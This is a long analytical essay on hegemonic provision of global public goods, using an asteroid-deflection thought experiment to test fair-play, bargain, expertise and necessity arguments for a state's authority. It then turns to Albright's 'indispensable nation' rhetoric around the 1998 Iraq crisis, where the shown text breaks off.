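# Hegemonic Provision of Global Public Goods as a Claim to Act for Humanity

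## Public goods, hegemons and what a provider can claim

A dominant state often supplies benefits that reach people far outside its borders. Its navy keeps shipping routes open, its central bank lends to foreign banks in a panic, and its laboratories produce a vaccine that other countries use. Political scientists call such a state a hegemon, meaning one with enough economic and military power to set and enforce the main rules among states. Britain held that position for much of the nineteenth century. The United States has held it since 1945, though scholars disagree about how firmly. Some politicians and writers in both countries have treated this record of benefits as a reason for their state to make decisions that affect everyone. Their reasoning holds only if a state that has long supplied benefits to the whole world may therefore act for the whole world.

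Hegemonic stability theory, which is about fifty years old, is the main explanation in economics and political science for why a state would supply such benefits. Whether supplying them entitles the state to anything is a separate question about rights. The theory comes first here because it shows what a hegemon does for other countries, what it does for itself, and who pays.

### Public goods, club goods and free riding

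Economists define a public good as something that nobody can shut others out of and that one person's use does not diminish for others. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*, Bob pays for a streetlight but cannot stop his neighbour Sally from benefiting from it, and her walking home under the light leaves him no less of it. A global public good has the same features but reaches people in all countries. The eradication of smallpox is about as pure a case as exists. Other things called global public goods are less pure. Kaul and colleagues (2003), in *Why Do Global Public Goods Matter Today?*, give the example of international civil aviation, because aircraft could not cross the world quickly and safely if national services did not work to common standards. But any government can exclude another country's planes by closing its airspace to them.

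A club good, such as a cinema, is one that many people can share but from which the provider can exclude people. Satellite navigation could be an international example. Anomaly (2009), reviewing Scott Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?*, lists a global positioning system among the goods that one nation can supply to all, but only in the absence of some means of exclusion. If the owner scrambled the signal and gave the key only to its friends, the system would become a club good. Whether a good is a public good or a club good can therefore change with technology and law. Radio broadcasts, for example, stopped being public goods once broadcasters could easily keep non-payers from tuning in. The difference matters in practice to a hegemon because a provider that can exclude people can also bargain with them.

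When people can't be excluded from a good, they are tempted to free ride, enjoying it without contributing to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates this with a radio station that costs 150 and is worth 100 each to Bob and Sally. If they split the cost, each comes out 25 ahead. If Bob pays alone, he loses 50 and Sally gains 100. Whatever Sally does, Bob does better by keeping his money, and she is in the same position, so neither pays and they get no station. Countries face the same problem with cutting greenhouse gas emissions, since each gains from the others' cuts whether or not it makes its own.

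A national government solves the problem by taxing people. Barrett, in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), stresses that there is no world government to do this. The United Nations cannot tax, and a state that dislikes a treaty can decline to join it, as the United States did with the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. Global public goods therefore depend on somebody choosing to provide them.

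The number of countries that must make that choice depends on the good. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that the supply of a public good is not always the sum of everyone's efforts, although economists had usually assumed it was. With a best-shot good, supply depends on the largest single effort. When a house is on fire, for example, one call to the fire brigade is enough. With a weakest-link good, supply depends on the smallest effort. If one tenant leaves the front door of a block of flats unlocked, the whole building is insecure.

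In *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods*, an essay for Resources, Barrett uses an asteroid and smallpox as his international examples. One capable country could deflect an asteroid for everyone, but smallpox was a weakest-link problem. The last naturally occurring case was in Somalia in 1977, and eradication required health workers there to isolate the patient and vaccinate the people he had met. No great power could have done this from its own territory. Climate change fits Hirshleifer's older pattern, in which the outcome depends on the sum of all efforts. When Barrett wrote, after the 2007 climate talks in Bali, neither the United States nor China accounted for more than a quarter of the problem. A hegemon can therefore truthfully claim to have provided some global public goods for everyone, but only to have helped provide others.

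Hirshleifer also concluded that voluntary supply falls short by more with best-shot goods than with ordinary ones, and by less with weakest-link goods, where anyone who shirks also spoils the result for himself. Barrett is nonetheless confident that somebody would stop the asteroid. Both can be right, because each state that could do a job would rather another paid, but if waiting would be ruinous for even one of them, that state has reason to go ahead. Whether the good is supplied depends largely on how much the largest beneficiary stands to gain compared with the cost.

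### When one state pays for everyone

Suppose a good costs 100 and brings the world benefits worth 300. A state that receives 40 percent of the benefits gains 120, so it comes out 20 ahead even if it pays the full cost. It therefore supplies the good alone, and the rest of the world receives benefits worth 180 without paying. If the largest state receives only 30 percent, it would gain 90, which is less than the cost, so it does not act. The world then loses a net benefit of 200, even though the good's cost and total benefits have not changed. In this example, a state gains from supplying the good alone only if it receives more than a third of the benefits.

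In what the economist Mancur Olson called a privileged group, one member gains enough from a public good to pay for all of it alone. According to Barrett, if countries must supply a good either in full or not at all, and the country that benefits most would gain more than the good costs, somebody will probably supply it, quite possibly that country by itself. Polio vaccine met this condition, with the United States as the top beneficiary. Vaccines for many tropical diseases do not, because the countries that could afford the research have little to fear from the diseases. Barrett cites an estimate that in 2000 a tenth of the world's health research money went to the 90 percent of the disease burden that affects the poorest people. A rich state's record of provision therefore includes the goods that were worth the price to that state and leaves out those that were worth it only to others.

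The state with a 30 percent share can still act with a partner. Two such states could each pay 50 and come out 40 ahead. Governments have shared costs this way for large laboratories such as CERN, the European centre for particle physics, which Barrett thinks no single country would have found worth building. Many public goods can also be supplied in larger or smaller amounts, and then even a hegemon supplies less than would be best for the world. If one more patrol ship costs 10 and brings the world 20, the state with the 40 percent share receives only 8, so it does not send the ship.

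Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, derived both results for military alliances and supported them with figures from NATO and the United Nations: members spend less in total than would be best for the group, and larger members pay more than their proportional share. Zeckhauser (2015) later explained that this happens because a player twice as big gets twice the benefit from each unit of the good, other things being equal. He also recalled that the United States was getting as much help from its allies as it should have expected. American officials could correctly complain that the burden was unequal, but the theory explains the inequality by the size of the American stake, without assuming that the United States was generous or its allies unusually mean.

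### Hegemonic stability theory

Charles Kindleberger, an economist who had worked on the Marshall Plan, applied the idea of the single payer to the world economy. In *The World in Depression*, his 1973 history of the 1930s slump, he argued that an international economy stays stable only if some country stabilizes it. That country must keep its market open to goods that producers elsewhere are desperate to sell, make long-term loans abroad when times are bad, and provide cash against sound commercial paper in a panic, when nobody else will. Britain had done this before 1914, but in 1929 "the British couldn't and the United States wouldn't," a line Eichengreen and DeLong quote in their new preface to the book.

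The political scientist Robert Keohane named hegemonic stability theory in 1980, though he did not accept it. The theory holds that an open and stable world economy needs one dominant state to supply and enforce it. Webb and Krasner (1989), in *Hegemonic stability theory*, set out the reasoning behind Kindleberger's version. Every country benefits from stability whether or not it helps to produce it. A small or medium-sized country knows that its own contribution will hardly change the outcome, so it pursues its private interests and hopes that others will contribute. If all countries are like this, the system has too little stability. A hegemon is large enough for its own effort to determine the outcome, and it has enough at stake to make that effort.

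*State Power and the Structure of International Trade* (Krasner 1976) examines why a hegemon would want open trade. Krasner assumed that states pursue national income, economic growth, social stability and political power. For a state much larger and more advanced than its partners, open trade raises income, and also growth for as long as the state keeps its technical lead. The social disruption is mild, because foreign trade is a small part of a large economy and skilled workers can change jobs more easily. Open trade also adds to the state's power over its partners. They would lose much more than it would if trade stopped, so its threats to stop trade are credible. Small countries usually join willingly because they gain so much. Krasner found middle-sized countries harder to predict, and wrote that the hegemon can "entice or compel" others with access to its market, with ruinous competition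 in third countries, or in extreme cases with force.

*The Political Economy of International Relations* (Gilpin 1987) argues that power alone does not produce an open economy, as the Soviet bloc of the time showed. The dominant state must believe in free markets, and other strong states must see some advantage in them, because a hegemon can encourage those states to follow the rules but cannot force them. By Gilpin's count, these conditions had been met only twice, under Britain from 1815 to 1914 and under the United States after 1945. The conditions do not last, because open markets spread wealth and technology to rising competitors while the hegemon bears the cost of defending the system and tires of free riders. With the numbers used above, its share of the benefit falls from 40 percent toward 30. The record of open markets and emergency lending can help to show whether history supports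 the theory.

Kindleberger, Krasner and Gilpin held somewhat different versions of the theory. *The limits of hegemonic stability theory* (Snidal 1985) and later *A Really Big Question* (Cohen 2008) both separate a benevolent version from a coercive one. Under benevolent hegemony, the leading state bears the cost itself. Kindleberger thought it had to accept "an undue share of the burdens" in order to lead. A coercive hegemon makes others pay, for example by threatening to cut off their trade or investment. Webb and Krasner noted a further disagreement. Kindleberger assumed that all countries want an open economy and that the only obstacle is organizing one. Gilpin and Krasner allowed that a country might resist openness even when it would gain from it, because a rival would gain more.

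The example of the good that costs 100 shows how much the two versions can differ. A benevolent hegemon with a 40 percent share pays 100, receives 120 and leaves the others with 180. A coercive hegemon supplies the same good, then extracts 150 from the others by threatening their exports. It ends up 170 ahead and they keep 30, which is still more than they would have without the good. An observer who knew only that the good existed and left everyone better off could not tell which hegemon had supplied it. Real cases tend to be mixed. Gilpin described Britain and the United States as stabilizers of the world economy, but also described how both profited from issuing the currency that everyone else used, and how the United States gave friendly states access to its capital markets and denied it to enemies. To that extent the United States supplied a club good, a point that critics of the theory,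 and Gowa, in *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups*, have argued over at length.

### What the theory leaves out

This theory is about who will supply a good. It contains no premise about who may decide for others, and none can be derived from its arithmetic. That 120 is more than 100 is a reason to expect the state to act, but it has no bearing on whether a citizen of another country should do as that state directs.

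Gilpin came closest to the subject when he wrote that hegemony rests on a general belief in its legitimacy, and that it weakens once other states see the hegemon as self-serving. This explains what sustains a hegemonic system, but it doesn't establish that the hegemon has a right to lead, because other governments can be wrong about that. Looking ahead in 1973, Kindleberger listed three good outcomes for the world economy: revived American leadership, European leadership, and the transfer of sovereignty to international institutions. He judged the third the most attractive, but perhaps the least likely because such institutions were hard to build. On this view, a hegemon is a second-best substitute for an authority that all countries share.

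The gap matters more because supplying a good involves many decisions. Governments must decide how much of the good to produce, in what form, and at whose risk, and people who dislike the answer cannot opt out of a public good, as the Stanford Encyclopedia observes of national defence. Barrett doubts that the world has a single collective preference that a decision-maker could consult. He writes that any world government would favour some groups over others, and there is no obvious reason why a hegemon would do better. Barrett himself had counted a worldwide ban on therapeutic cloning as a global public good, and Anomaly objects that what people everywhere want is different from what some moral theory says they ought to want. A state that says it is supplying a good to humanity may have decided on humanity's behalf that the thing is good. Kaul and colleagues (2003), in *How to Improve the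 Provision of Global Public Goods*, complained that decision-making about such goods "systematically excludes some of those affected."

### Four claims a provider might make

A state whose navy patrols a busy international strait, for example, at a cost of 100 and with the benefits already described, might argue that supplying these benefits entitles it to any of four things. Each would require more of other countries than the one before.

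The most modest claim a provider can make is that it is permitted to act, meaning that it has no duty not to. The state may send its ships on patrol without asking anyone, but other countries owe it nothing for doing so. They can decline to help, criticize the patrol, or run their own.

A provider may also claim repayment of its costs. If countries owe shares in proportion to what they receive, those that get 60 percent of the patrol's benefit owe 60 of the 100 it cost, not the 180 it is worth to them. They owe less if the provider has already collected in other ways, such as through the profits of its currency or payments it extracted by threats. Paying a share does not oblige a country to obey the provider, and in practice it tends to lead the payers to ask for a say in decisions, as Barrett found with United Nations peacekeeping. The permanent members of the Security Council decide which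 missions to support and carry most of the expense, and the more of it they share with other countries, the more pressure they face to change the voting rules or the membership.

A claim to non-interference goes further, because it limits what others may do. They must not mine the strait, harass the patrol or shelter the pirates it is chasing. They are otherwise free to run their own affairs and need not join in.

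The strongest claim is to authority, a right to give directions that others have a duty to follow. With authority, the commander of the patrol could order a foreign merchant ship to stop and submit to a search, and its captain would be wrong to refuse. Authority differs from the power to force the captain to stop, which hegemons have usually had. Leaders who speak of acting for humanity often mean authority together with standing, the status that entitles an actor to decide or act on behalf of others. A lawyer, for example, has standing to accept a settlement because her client gave her that power.

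Evidence for one of these claims does not necessarily support the others. Evidence that the patrol wronged nobody helps to show that it was permitted, and the accounts of who paid bear on whether repayment is owed, but neither is evidence that foreign captains must obey. Philosophers have offered different arguments for each claim, and those arguments need to be weighed separately. This report uses the four claims to assess all the cases that follow, from Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade to American policy on artificial intelligence. Each case requires establishing what the state supplied, who bore the cost, whom the state could shut out, and whether the people it acted for had any part in the decision.

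## Does supplying a benefit give a right to decide for others?

Suppose an asteroid about a kilometre across is due to strike north-eastern Brazil in eight years. The impact would destroy the region, and its dust would ruin harvests on every continent. Only the United States has a rocket and a nuclear device able to deflect it. The asteroid in Barrett's essay for Resources was larger and would almost certainly have killed everybody. This smaller one is a better test of what the United States may decide for other countries, because a failed mission could harm one of them in particular.

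Engineers would change the asteroid's speed so that it reached Earth's orbit a few minutes too early or too late to hit the planet. According to Byers and Boley (2023), in *Planetary Defence*, moving its path by one Earth radius takes a change of about 3.5 centimetres per second, divided by the number of years of warning. With eight years, that is 4.4 millimetres per second, for a body travelling at roughly 30 kilometres per second. If the asteroid is heading for the centre of the planet's face, a shift of slightly more than one radius makes it miss. Half the necessary push would bring it down about 3,300 kilometres from the original target. Depending on the asteroid's path, that could be in Senegal. Pushing it the opposite way would put Uruguay at risk instead. The push could well fall short, because its strength depends on how much of the surface the explosion vaporizes, which nobody can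 know exactly beforehand.

Somebody must therefore choose between endangering Senegal and endangering Uruguay, because otherwise the asteroid will hit Brazil. There are at least four arguments that might justify leaving that choice to the United States, based on fairness, a bargain, competence, and the lack of anyone else who could do the job.

### Fair play

In 1955 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart proposed that people who restrict their own freedom by following the rules of a joint enterprise have a right "to a similar submission" from others who have benefited. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* (2007) treats this as the classic statement of the principle of fair play, which John Rawls adopted in a 1964 essay. A hegemon could argue from this principle that those who benefit from a burden others carry must carry a similar burden themselves. On this argument,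 American taxpayers carried the burden of the mission and Senegal benefited, so Senegal owes the United States something in return, perhaps compliance with American plans.

That last step is hard to reconcile with Hart's wording, which gives the right to people who have themselves submitted to the rules. A state that draws up its own plan and answers to nobody has made a sacrifice, but it hasn't submitted to any rules. Rawls later concluded that most citizens, even of a reasonably just society, have no general obligation to obey its laws. He based their duty to comply on a natural duty to support just institutions instead.

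Robert Nozick attacked the principle itself. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* recounts his example, in which some of your neighbours set up a public address system and assign each of the neighbourhood's 365 residents a day to play records, read the news and tell stories on it. You have enjoyed some of the broadcasts but never agreed to take part, and now your turn has come. Nozick thought you plainly had no duty to give up your day. If you did, he argued, anyone could put you in their debt by doing you favours you had not requested.

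A. John Simmons explained the problem by distinguishing accepting a benefit from merely receiving it. Someone who takes a plate of food at a shared supper has accepted it, while someone who lives in a defended country has only received defence, because they had no way to decline it. Simmons allowed that people can accept even a good of this kind if they think it worth what they contribute and know that it comes from a cooperative scheme. But he doubted that many citizens know this, because they tend to think of public services as things they buy from the government with their taxes. A Senegalese farmer whose harvest the mission saved is even less a member of such a scheme, since on Barrett's reasoning the Americans would have launched the rocket for their own sake.

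George Klosko, the principle's leading defender, replied that some goods create obligations whether or not anyone accepts them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he sets three conditions: the good must be worth the recipients' effort, anyone can be presumed to want it because a satisfactory life is impossible without it, and the scheme must distribute its benefits and burdens fairly. Nozick's broadcasts do not create obligations because they are worth little. Protection from an asteroid easily meets the second condition. Simmons answered that Klosko was no longer relying on fairness but assuming a natural duty to help supply essential goods. If Simmons is right, Senegal would have had a duty to help protect people from the asteroid whoever led the effort, and would not have owed that duty to the United States.

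Even if Klosko is right that a debt exists, how it must be repaid is open to dispute. *Fair Play and Discretionary Response* (Klosko 2025) addresses a challenge from Jiafeng Zhu, who found a "justificatory gap" between owing a return and having to obey. In Zhu's example, a runner named John benefits from neighbours who clean the communal paths every Saturday. He refuses to join them but bakes them cakes each week, which they enjoy. John seems to have settled his debt without following anyone's rules. Senegal might likewise offer money, or a site for a telescope, and consider its debt settled.

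Klosko accepts that answer for paths but rejects it for national defence. His example is Alicia, who must begin two years of military service at 18 and would rather make documentaries about the army. He gives two reasons why she may not do this instead. People overrate their own contributions, so her films may be a smaller sacrifice than she thinks. She would also have to allow everyone else the same freedom, which might leave the country with no defence. Klosko concludes that when people cannot do without a good, they must do what the rules require.

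Klosko offers the most direct route from a benefit to a duty of obedience, but the details of his case count against a hegemon with an asteroid to deflect. Defence has to continue year after year, whereas an asteroid has to be deflected only once. When Klosko imagines neighbours trimming trees that need it only once a decade, he thinks that a man who works in the community garden instead has a strong case, because the trees have already been trimmed. The same reasoning applies once the asteroid has been deflected. Defence also depends on many people following one plan. Klosko cites the War Production Board of 1942, under which American factories built some 300,000 aircraft and almost stopped making cars. The asteroid mission does not require factories in Senegal to follow such a plan.

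Klosko also requires that the people bound by the rules have a vote on them, and the Senegalese have no vote in Washington. In another of his examples, Clara's neighbours trim the trees and then tell her to repay them by painting the firehouse red. He finds the demand unfair even if the work is no harder than theirs, because they chose their task and she had no say in hers. He argues that citizens of a state disagree about who should carry which burden, that nobody can prove the others wrong, and that only a vote treats them as equals.

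The search for asteroids, by contrast, never ends and needs telescopes in many places. Byers and Boley note that surveys cover the southern sky poorly, which is why NASA was paying for two more telescopes in the southern hemisphere. If the countries involved voted on rules for a shared search, each could be obliged to follow them under Klosko's reasoning. The authority would then belong to the scheme, and the United States would be bound by it too.

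Fair play may still support asking beneficiaries to pay, as Stephen Miran, then President Trump's chief economic adviser, asked America's allies to do in 2025. In the asteroid case, Senegal could fairly subtract the value of the risk it ran from its share of the cost, and even a small chance of losing much of the country might be worth more than that share. It could also argue that it might have done better under a joint mission in which it helped choose which way to push the asteroid. Critics of fair play have made the same objection about states, because an obligation to support whatever scheme exists ignores better ones that people might have built.

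### Order in return for obedience

In *Hierarchy in International Relations* (2009), the political scientist David Lake described authority between states as the result of a bargain. A dominant state supplies a weaker one with order, including protection from attack and secure conditions for trade. The weaker state values this order more than the freedom it gives up, and in return it recognizes the dominant state's right to command it within certain limits. In Lake's view, this authority exists because the people subject to it treat it as rightful and keep renewing the bargain by complying, so it doesn't require a treaty or a world constitution.

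Lake estimated how much authority the United States held over each country from such signs as American troops stationed there, the lack of other alliances, a currency tied to the dollar and dependence on American trade. Countries that ranked as more subordinate spent less of their income on defence, traded more, and were more likely to join the dominant state's wars. These patterns are consistent with a bargain, but also with dependence or fear, since a government may host foreign troops because it wants protection or because it is afraid to ask them to leave. Lake answered that pure coercion would take too many resources to sustain for long. That is a reason to think that authority exists in many of these relationships, but it does not establish that any particular government agreed freely.

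A bargain binds only those who made it. If Brazil had accepted American leadership on defence, an American official might claim some right to direct Brazil's part in the asteroid mission. Senegal, which had accepted no such leadership, would owe no obedience under that bargain, and Brazil could not agree to it on Senegal's behalf. In Lake's account, the dominant state holds authority over each subordinate separately, so fifty such relationships give it authority over only those fifty countries. Even within a subordinate country, those who made the bargain may be a small group. Lake's later book *Indirect Rule* (2024) describes how the United States has governed abroad through elites whose interests were close to its own. In such places, other citizens could reasonably deny that they had agreed to anything.

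A hegemon also cannot easily bargain over stopping the asteroid. A state can offer protection in return for obedience because it can station troops in one country and not in the next. It cannot save the harvests of obedient countries alone, and if it needs to launch for its own sake, a threat not to launch is not credible. The bargain works with club goods, but a claim to act for humanity usually rests on public ones. A hegemon willing to let its own people suffer could make the threat credible, but a promise that Senegal gave under that threat would have little moral force. Thomas Hobbes thought that people who submit to a conqueror have consented to his rule, but few philosophers now agree.

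On Lake's account, a dominant state loses its authority when it stops providing order, because subordinate states gave up their freedom in exchange for that order. Its authority also weakens if it exceeds the limits of the bargain. Lake therefore argues that a dominant state must restrain itself in ways that others can see and trust, for example by working through institutions it does not wholly control. Similarly, Klosko holds that fair play obligations may lapse when the benefits stop. On either view, past service does not create a permanent right to lead. If the United States cancelled its planetary defence programme after deflecting one asteroid, it could not use that mission to justify directing the response to the next.

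### Effectiveness

A different argument is that others would do better by following the provider, regardless of what they have received or promised. Joseph Raz gave the best-known version in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). According to his normal justification thesis, one party normally has authority over another if the second would comply better with the reasons that already apply to it by following the first party's directives than by deciding for itself. A patient who wants to recover, for example, may do better by taking the dose her doctor prescribes than by choosing her own. The hegemon would argue that every country has reason to avoid the impact, that each is more likely to avoid it by following American instructions, and that the United States therefore has authority over them on this subject.

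The argument works in one respect. Suppose that, a year into the mission, India also becomes able to reach the asteroid. If the Americans speed the asteroid up while the Indians slow it down, the two pushes cancel and it still hits. India wants the mission to succeed, and it may serve that aim best by following the American schedule. On Raz's account the United States would then have authority over India's launch, including a right to tell India not to launch. Other countries might have similar reasons to close their airspace on launch day, or to evacuate a coast when the team tracking the asteroid told them to.

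Authority of this kind is narrow. Raz pointed out that an expert pharmacologist may not be subject to the government's authority on drug safety, although most people are. Likewise, a country whose astronomers were as good as NASA's could trust its own calculation, unless it needed to follow a common plan. Skill at moving an asteroid also does not determine which country should bear the risk. Senegal's government has strong reasons to protect the Senegalese, and it is hard to see how accepting an American decision to push the asteroid toward them would help it do so. Raz also excluded matters that are more important for people to decide for themselves than to decide correctly, and whether a country should risk its own destruction is plausibly one of them.

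The philosopher Stephen Darwall objected that giving reliable guidance does not give someone authority. A man who ignores an excellent financial adviser may be foolish, but he has not wronged the adviser, who had no right to his obedience. If Darwall is right, India would make a mistake by launching against American advice, and might wrong the people it endangered, but it would not wrong the United States. Raz's defenders can reply that people often treat directions as binding when they come from someone who is successfully managing an emergency. This reply has some force when lives depend on following a single plan, though the duty to obey may then be owed to the people at risk and not to the person in charge.

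In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane proposed a fuller standard for when an institution such as the World Trade Organization has a right to make rules and expect compliance. Under their standard, the institution must not persist in violating basic human rights. It must provide benefits that people could not get without it, and its legitimacy comes into doubt if a feasible alternative would do much better. It must also have integrity, meaning that its conduct matches its stated goals and procedures. Outsiders need enough information to judge whether it meets these conditions, and a way to challenge and revise the terms on which it is accountable. The institution also needs the continuing consent of democratic states.

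An American mission run in secret would meet part of this standard. It would bring an enormous benefit, and with only weeks of warning there might be no alternative. With eight years, several countries could probably plan a mission together and have the United States launch it. If American officials claimed to act for all humanity while choosing the direction of the push to protect an ally, they would fail the integrity test. To meet the remaining conditions, they would have to publish the orbital data and the estimated risk to each country, let outside scientists check both, and give governments a chance to change the plan. They would also need democratic states to keep agreeing to the arrangement. A hegemon that met these conditions would be acting more like an agent of other countries than like their ruler. A good record of past missions would not excuse it from any of these steps.

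### Necessity

The remaining argument applies when one state alone can act and the consequences of inaction would be terrible. If every country had to consent, any one of them could condemn the rest to those consequences by refusing. A rule with that result is unreasonable, so the state that can act may do so without their consent.

International law leaves room for this argument because it does not clearly settle who decides. Byers and Boley ask whether the choice belongs to the United Nations Security Council, and what would happen if one of its five permanent members vetoed a mission. They also ask whether necessity would excuse a state that acted illegally on its own. A state might need that excuse, because a 1963 treaty bans nuclear explosions in space. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, restated the rule on necessity in 2001. A state may break an obligation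 if that is the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent peril. It may not do so if this would seriously impair an essential interest of the states to which it owes the obligation, and it may still have to pay compensation. Brazil's danger would meet the first part of the rule. Whether the second part protects Senegal depends on how large Senegal's risk is. Even when the rule applies, it excuses a state for breaking an obligation but does not give it a right to command others.

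The size of the asteroid changes the moral question as well. If it would kill everyone, as in Barrett's example, Senegal has nothing to lose from an attempt that might fail, and its objection would be weak. With the kilometre-wide asteroid, Senegal would lose a harvest if nobody acted, but a push that fell short could destroy much of the country. Imposing a small risk of that may be justified when millions of Brazilians would otherwise die. But it does not follow that the Senegalese must cooperate, because one person may be permitted to turn a danger toward another without the other being obliged to let it happen.

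Martin and Moore examine a similar conflict over solar geoengineering, in which a state would spray particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet. They expect other governments to see the risks of one state's project as a threat to their national security, and perhaps to consider using force against it. Legal institutions would do little to prevent either the project or the use of force. Bodansky (2018) notes in *Solar Geoengineering and International Law* that only the Security Council has relevant power to issue binding decisions, and that it could not restrain one of its permanent members. The United States could therefore go ahead with an asteroid mission over Senegal's objection, and so could China or Russia if either had the rocket. An American who justifies the mission by necessity has to accept the same argument from them.

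The argument for acting without consent is often confused with a broader proposal to weaken the rule that states are bound only by what they have agreed to. Guzman (2012) argues in *Against Consent* that commitment to this rule has become a serious obstacle to solving common problems. In *The Decay of Consent*, Krisch (2014) describes a wider movement among international lawyers who cite global public goods as a reason to weaken it. The most common proposal is an international institution that decides by majority vote, which could bind any state in the minority, including the United States. Krisch has some sympathy with the moral case for weakening the rule but calls it one-sided, because it leaves out arguments about "the right domain of decision making."

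Bodansky (2012), in *What's in a Concept?*, points out that best-shot, weakest-link and other public goods raise different governance problems. The consent rule does most harm where a good needs contributions from many countries, as with cutting greenhouse gas emissions. One large polluter that stays out of a climate treaty can spoil the result, so there is a real case for binding it against its will. The provider of a best-shot good needs nothing from other countries, so it has a good argument for going ahead but much less reason to give them orders. A hegemon therefore least needs authority over others for the goods it can most truthfully claim to have supplied alone.

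A defender of this right could turn to David Estlund's theory of normative consent, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Most people accept that an agreement to become someone's slave has no force, because such an agreement is wrong. Estlund argues that a refusal also has no force when refusing is wrong, so a person who ought to have accepted an authority must obey it as if she had. On this view, if Senegal ought to accept the mission, its refusal would be void. Critics reply that the reasons that make refusal wrong may create the duty directly, without any authority. Senegal may have a duty not to sabotage a rocket that will probably save millions of people, but it would have that duty whoever launched the rocket. Refusing may also not be wrong if the mission would put Senegal in serious danger that a joint plan could avoid.

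### When the only provider is wrong

All of this assumes that the provider has judged the mission correctly. Klosko stresses how easily people believe that what suits them also benefits others, and governments can make the same mistake. American planners might honestly underestimate the danger to Senegal because the alternative would endanger a closer ally, or they might choose a cheaper spacecraft and overestimate its chances of success.

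When countries act separately, they can learn from one another. Klosko compares Denmark, which largely closed down during the COVID-19 pandemic, with Sweden, which kept schools and restaurants open. By January 2023 Sweden had recorded 22,645 deaths among 10.4 million people, and Denmark 8,013 among 5.87 million. Klosko does not conclude that Sweden chose wrongly, since its people kept freedoms that the Danes lost. Each country chose for itself, and others could compare the results. If only one state can reach an asteroid, others will have no second result to compare, and everyone will live with that state's choice, including those who warned against it.

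Outside checks could make a dangerous launch much less likely. Suppose that each government's experts have a one-in-ten chance of judging a dangerous plan to be safe. If only the United States can launch, the plan goes ahead one time in ten. If five states could each launch alone and their mistakes were independent, at least one would go ahead about 41 percent of the time. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), and it favours having a single provider. But if a launch required the approval of three of the five, the chance of approving the dangerous plan would fall below 1 percent. The same rule would make mistaken rejections of good plans rarer. In practice the experts would share data and methods, so their mistakes would not be fully independent and the benefit would be smaller.

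The provider can answer that consultation takes time and that negotiations could fail. By Byers and Boley's rule, waiting from eight years before impact until four would double the required change in the asteroid's velocity, from 4.4 to 8.8 millimetres per second, and with one year left it would be 35. The Outer Space Institute warns, in a document prepared for an asteroid response exercise, that states might begin by cooperating and then disagree about whether to use a nuclear device. These are good reasons to set a deadline for objections but weaker reasons to refuse to hear any, because a government with eight years of warning can have its calculations checked in the first few months and still launch in time.

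### How far each argument reaches

Fair play can support a claim to repayment, less a deduction for the risks the provider imposed. It can support authority only where those who must obey have a fair vote on the rules, and then the authority belongs to the shared scheme. Lake's bargain gives authority only over states that freely made it, and only while the order lasts. Raz's argument supports limited authority over technical matters, such as the timing of India's launch, if his critics are wrong to treat such guidance as advice. Buchanan and Keohane's standard could justify a broader right to make rules, but a hegemon would have to share control to meet it.

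Necessity supports permission to act when the danger is grave and no better plan is available. It can also support a claim that other countries should not interfere. That claim is clearest against a country that would block the mission for prestige or profit, and weaker against a country that the mission itself endangers. None of the four arguments gives the United States standing to accept that danger on Senegal's behalf. Senegal could give it that standing by agreeing to the plan, so the United States has a good reason to ask while there is time.

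## The United States as the indispensable nation, from Albright to the 2025 security strategy

American officials have seldom defended their country's role abroad with arguments like Klosko's or Raz's. Since the 1990s they have more often called the United States "the indispensable nation." Madeleine Albright, secretary of state from 1997 to 2001, made the phrase famous in February 1998. The Clinton administration was then preparing to bomb Iraq because Saddam Hussein's government was obstructing the United Nations inspectors who had been looking for its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons since the Gulf War of 1991. Albright had to explain why the United States might attack even if few other countries joined it.

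On 18 February, Albright appeared on ABC television with the secretary of defense, William Cohen, and the national security adviser, Sandy Berger. The interviewer, Ted Koppel, said that other governments were losing their resolve and asked whether the United States would act alone, perhaps many times over many years. According to the transcript in the USIS Washington File's *Albright, Cohen, Berger Intv on ABC-TV's "Nightline"* (1998), Albright replied that he underestimated foreign support, but that "if we have to go it alone, we will go it alone." She added that the United States was the only superpower and could "see further," and that the threat was to "all our societies." The Nation's *We Are Not an Indispensable Nation* quotes her blunter statement on NBC the next morning: "If we have to use force, it is because we are America."

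Albright's reasons do not all support the same claim. The UN Security Council had ordered Iraq to open its weapons sites, so a strike might have counted as enforcing the rules of a body with some standing to make them. But the Council had not authorized a strike, and France, Russia and China, three of its five permanent members, opposed one. American strength showed that the United States could act alone, but not that it was entitled to. Her remaining reason, American foresight, is a claim to competence, which Raz thought could sometimes support authority, and it can be checked against later events.

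Koppel asked the officials why they would risk losing the inspectors by bombing Iraq again, since they agreed that the inspectors had eliminated more weapons than the 1991 bombing had. Berger answered that Iraq had already made the inspectors' work impossible. The UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, then negotiated a deal that postponed the attack, but the United States and Britain bombed Iraq that December. The inspectors left just before the bombing and did not return for almost four years. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq to remove weapons stockpiles that turned out not to exist. The historian Andrew Bacevich, whose criticism appears in The American Conservative's *The Myopia of Interventionists*, wrote that events since 1998 had repeatedly caught Albright's "we" by surprise.

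Earlier on 18 February the three officials had faced an audience at Ohio State University. An index of press coverage, *19 February 1998* (1998), lists a Washington Post report that the crowd booed them and shouted them down. On the way there Albright had said that "we're not afraid of our public," and afterwards she took the reception as a sign of a vibrant democracy. The same day's Post reported that opposition to a strike on Iraq was widespread in Jordan, where people feared economic damage and a large influx of Iraqi refugees. Unlike the Ohio audience, Jordanians could not question the officials who proposed to act for everyone's safety, even though they lived next to Iraq.

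### What "indispensable" means

Albright did not invent the phrase "indispensable nation". In *President Clinton's Foreign Policy*, an extract from his 2003 memoir, Sidney Blumenthal recalls hitting on it in conversations with the historian James Chace after the war in Bosnia. Blumenthal, who later became an adviser to Clinton, mentioned it to one of Albright's aides in 1996. He meant that only the United States had the power to guarantee global security, and that joint efforts by many countries would fail without it.

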